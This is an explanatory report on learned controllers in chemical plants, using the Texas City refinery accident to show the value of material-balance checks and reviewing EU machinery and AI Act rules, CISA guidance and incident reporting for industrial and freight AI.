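A check on the level reading alone would not have raised an alarm. Readings between 78% and 99% were common during start-ups, although the written procedure called for 50%. Operators kept the level high because they expected it to drop as the tower heated, and because losing flow from the bottom of the tower could shut down the furnace. On the day of the accident, the reading dropped as they expected.

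A policy trained to copy earlier start-ups could have learned the same habit. Most of the unit's 19 start-ups in five years had departed from the written procedure. The policy would have learned from those records that a high, slowly falling level is normal and that the right response is to hold liquid back. Ten networks trained on the same records might all have agreed, as the cooling models could, so a safety margin based on their disagreement would have stayed narrow.

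Other designs might have done better. The procedure told operators to put the outlet valve in automatic mode with a target of 50%. A simple PID loop with that target would have opened the valve, because the level reading was above 50% all morning. The reading was wrong by a factor of up to 20, but the true level was also above the target. A reinforcement learning policy rewarded for keeping the reading near 50% might also have opened the valve. If the reading had drifted below 50%, however, either controller would have closed the valve on an overfull tower.

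A learned controller also has the least experience during start-ups, when the plant is most dangerous. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of operations and found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal running. HOFLON's simulated records contain 100 start-ups, and this unit would have taken about 26 years to go through that many.

### Checking the level against the flows

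The best independent check was a material balance, which compares how much liquid enters the tower with how much leaves. At 10:10, the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. The outflow reading was also wrong, because the valve was closed and probably nothing was leaving.

Even with that error, the balance would have exposed the problem. The difference of 15,900 barrels a day is about 105 cubic metres an hour. The tower was 3.8 metres wide, with a cross-section of 11.4 square metres, so the level should have risen about 9.2 metres an hour. By 11:16, 85 minutes after the restart, it should have risen 13 metres, but the transmitter showed a fall of 6 centimetres. Correcting the outflow to zero gives a rise of 16.5 metres. Adding the 4 metres already in the tower gives a level of 20.5 metres, close to the CSB's figure of 20.

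The control system showed the two flows on different screens and didn't calculate the balance between them. In 1997, after explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Britain's HSE had recommended that control systems display such balances. A fixed rule could have stopped the feed whenever the level calculated from the flows differed from the level reading by more than a metre. At Texas City, this rule would have stopped the feed in less than seven minutes.

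If the feed meter reads 2% too low, the error in this calculated level grows by about 23 centimetres an hour, or more than five metres a day. The balance therefore works well over a start-up of a few hours but needs regular correction in continuous operation. The calculation must also include the vapour that leaves the top of the tower, which in normal running carries away about 40% of the feed.

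The pressure difference between the bottom and top of the tower would be a useful second check on the liquid level. If the liquid has a density of 600 kilograms per cubic metre, 2.4 metres of it adds about 14 kilopascals at the bottom, while 48 metres adds about 280. Heating would change these figures by some tens of per cent, which is too little to mask a twentyfold error in the level reading.

A learned system that received both flows might have detected the mismatch sooner than an operator switching between screens. But it would have no basis for relying on the flows over the level transmitter unless its training included cases in which the level reading was false and the flows were right.

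The tower also had two backups that should have revealed the true level. A separate high-level alarm failed because its parts were worn, and dirt had made the sight glass unreadable for years. Supervisors knew before the start-up that the transmitter and the sight glass needed repair. If three instruments each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. At Texas City all three were poorly maintained, so a joint failure was far more likely than that calculation would suggest. An independent trip can limit the damage from a learned controller's error only if somebody keeps the trip in working order.

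### Europe's rules for machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the European Union. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023).

Software can be a safety component under the regulation. It must be sold separately and serve a safety function, meaning that it is designed to remove or reduce a risk. Its failure must also endanger people, and the machine must be able to run without it. A program that stops a press when a hand enters it could qualify.

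The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The same applies to machinery with such systems built in. Makers of most other machines can assess their own products.

This category probably excludes most of the controllers in the earlier cases. The policy at Yokkaichi saves steam and keeps a liquid level steady, while separate alarms and interlocks provide protection. Its function is therefore operational, even though a bad decision could require the safety functions to act. Its behaviour also may not be "self-evolving", because engineers train each version before use and then keep it fixed. A distillation column may not count as a machine either, since the definition requires linked parts, at least one of which moves.

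Under the regulation, a digital change made after a machine enters service can be a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it. The change must also create or increase a risk that calls for new protective measures. A manufacturer that plans daily retraining from the start could therefore argue that no new version meets this definition, however much the policy's behaviour has changed since the original assessment.

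The regulation handles the lack of accident data sensibly. The Commission can add a type of machine to the list for outside assessment without waiting for repeated accidents, if the machine poses a serious potential risk and the methods for assessing that risk are uncertain. Every five years, starting in July 2025, member states must also send the Commission data on accidents and serious close calls involving the listed types of machine. They must report even when nothing has happened, which makes an empty record more informative. But five years is a long time in this field, and the data are collected by type of machine rather than by version of a control policy.

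### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some safety components. In July 2026, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed many of these requirements and changed how they apply to machinery.

| Date | What is due to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
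| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in many other regulated products, and new AI requirements for machinery |

Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, quoting the law's own reasons, that the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so many of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028, according to the legal summary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. That date is easy to misread in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which lists machinery among the products that must comply with the AI Act by August 2028.

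That leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the new requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this gap, citing the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the article points out that standards can't replace duties missing from the law.

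The criticism is fair, but the article overstates it by saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Besides the outside assessment, the regulation's Annex III bars self-evolving control systems from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, and requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions. These rules are narrower than the AI Act's, but they would help an investigator reconstruct a failure like the one in the forklift example.

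The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, features that only assist users or optimise performance are not automatically high-risk, provided their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

That condition is hard to apply to a process controller. Software that saves steam is an optimiser, but it could also overfill a column. Its owner could argue that an independent trip removes the danger, but the trip can also fail, so more frequent upsets would still mean more accidents. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on how much credit a regulator gives to the other layers of protection.

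Many chemical plants may also fall outside the December 2027 rules. The Act's category of critical infrastructure covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, manage road traffic, or supply water, gas, heating or electricity. It would include a learned safety function in a district heating network but not one in a synthetic rubber plant.

### Guidance for plants that already use AI

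In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published voluntary guidance for plant operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

The guidance addresses several problems from the earlier cases. It warns that a model can drift when conditions differ from its training data or when a plant changes its process, and that operators can lose the skills they need when the AI fails. It advises operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, the kind of check missing at Texas City.

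CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. The Yokkaichi policy and the cooling controllers go further than CISA advises by acting without approval for each step. Requiring approval would remove much of their benefit and wouldn't necessarily make them safer. At Texas City, the person in the loop believed the same false reading that a controller would have received. A reviewer adds protection mainly when they have information the software lacks.

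The guidance's strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The simulated fault-handling agents in the OperAItor study partly complied, because they couldn't bypass the plant's independent safety functions. But switching to a standby pump before a vessel runs dry is an operating decision that can also prevent an accident, and the guidance doesn't clearly distinguish operating decisions from safety decisions.

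Its worked example also shows how easily a company could overlook unfamiliar conditions. A fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and defines success as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. A model that fails completely on a new type of fault could still meet all three targets in a normal year.

Technical standards don't yet fill the gap. CISA notes that international AI standards are mostly suited to office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial plants. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. But it is a technical report, so it contains no requirements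 that a plant can be certified against. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is intended to include requirements.

### Unfamiliar conditions, fallbacks and incident reports

None of these texts sets a specific test for conditions outside the training data. The Machinery Regulation is built around intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the AI Act uses the same idea. Stuck sensors, blocked pipes and failed pumps are foreseeable even if the plant's records contain no examples, so an assessor could reasonably ask for tests of each. A rule for a fault that nobody has thought of is much harder to write. A regulator could instead require evidence that the controller hands over control when its predictions stop matching the plant, whatever the cause.

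The voluntary guidance on fallbacks is clearer than the law. CISA advises operators to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one way to achieve this. Neither sets a minimum number of practice handovers. A plant could therefore satisfy both even if its operators are out of practice with the fallback, as those at Yokkaichi may be.

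The AI Act has the strongest rule on incident reports, requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious injuries and serious damage to property or the environment. According to a note for the Northern Ireland Assembly, the future machinery requirements must also cover incident reporting and monitoring after sale.

Such a rule would cover an explosion but miss most of the warnings before it. Eight serious releases of flammable material had come from the same stack at Texas City in earlier years, and neither Amoco nor BP investigated them. The rule would also miss operator takeovers and blocked commands, because they cause no harm. These happen much more often than accidents, so counting them would show within months whether a controller was becoming less reliable.

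### Freight software falls outside these rules

The rules discussed here barely apply to software that reroutes freight. A program that rebooks containers isn't a machine, and it doesn't normally perform a safety function for one. The AI Act's infrastructure category covers safety components used in managing road traffic, but choosing a port or a lorry for one company's cargo isn't traffic management. CISA's guidance mentions AI agents that improve business processes, but it deals mainly with physical plant.

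Other laws still apply to the shipment. A company remains responsible for its contracts and customs declarations even when software prepares them, and cargoes such as medicines and dangerous chemicals have their own rules. Liability gives the company a reason to avoid expensive mistakes, but it usually takes effect after a loss and doesn't by itself produce public data on how often an agent fails.

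Lighter rules make sense for most freight, but the case for oversight is stronger when an agent handles medicines or when one vendor's software routes cargo for many companies at once. A vendor could be asked to test its agent on a closed destination and on false ship positions, to show that staff can take over the expected number of cases, and to report shipments the agent sent to the wrong place. These tests would cost far less than equivalent tests in a chemical plant because the records of the Hormuz closure already provide the scenarios.
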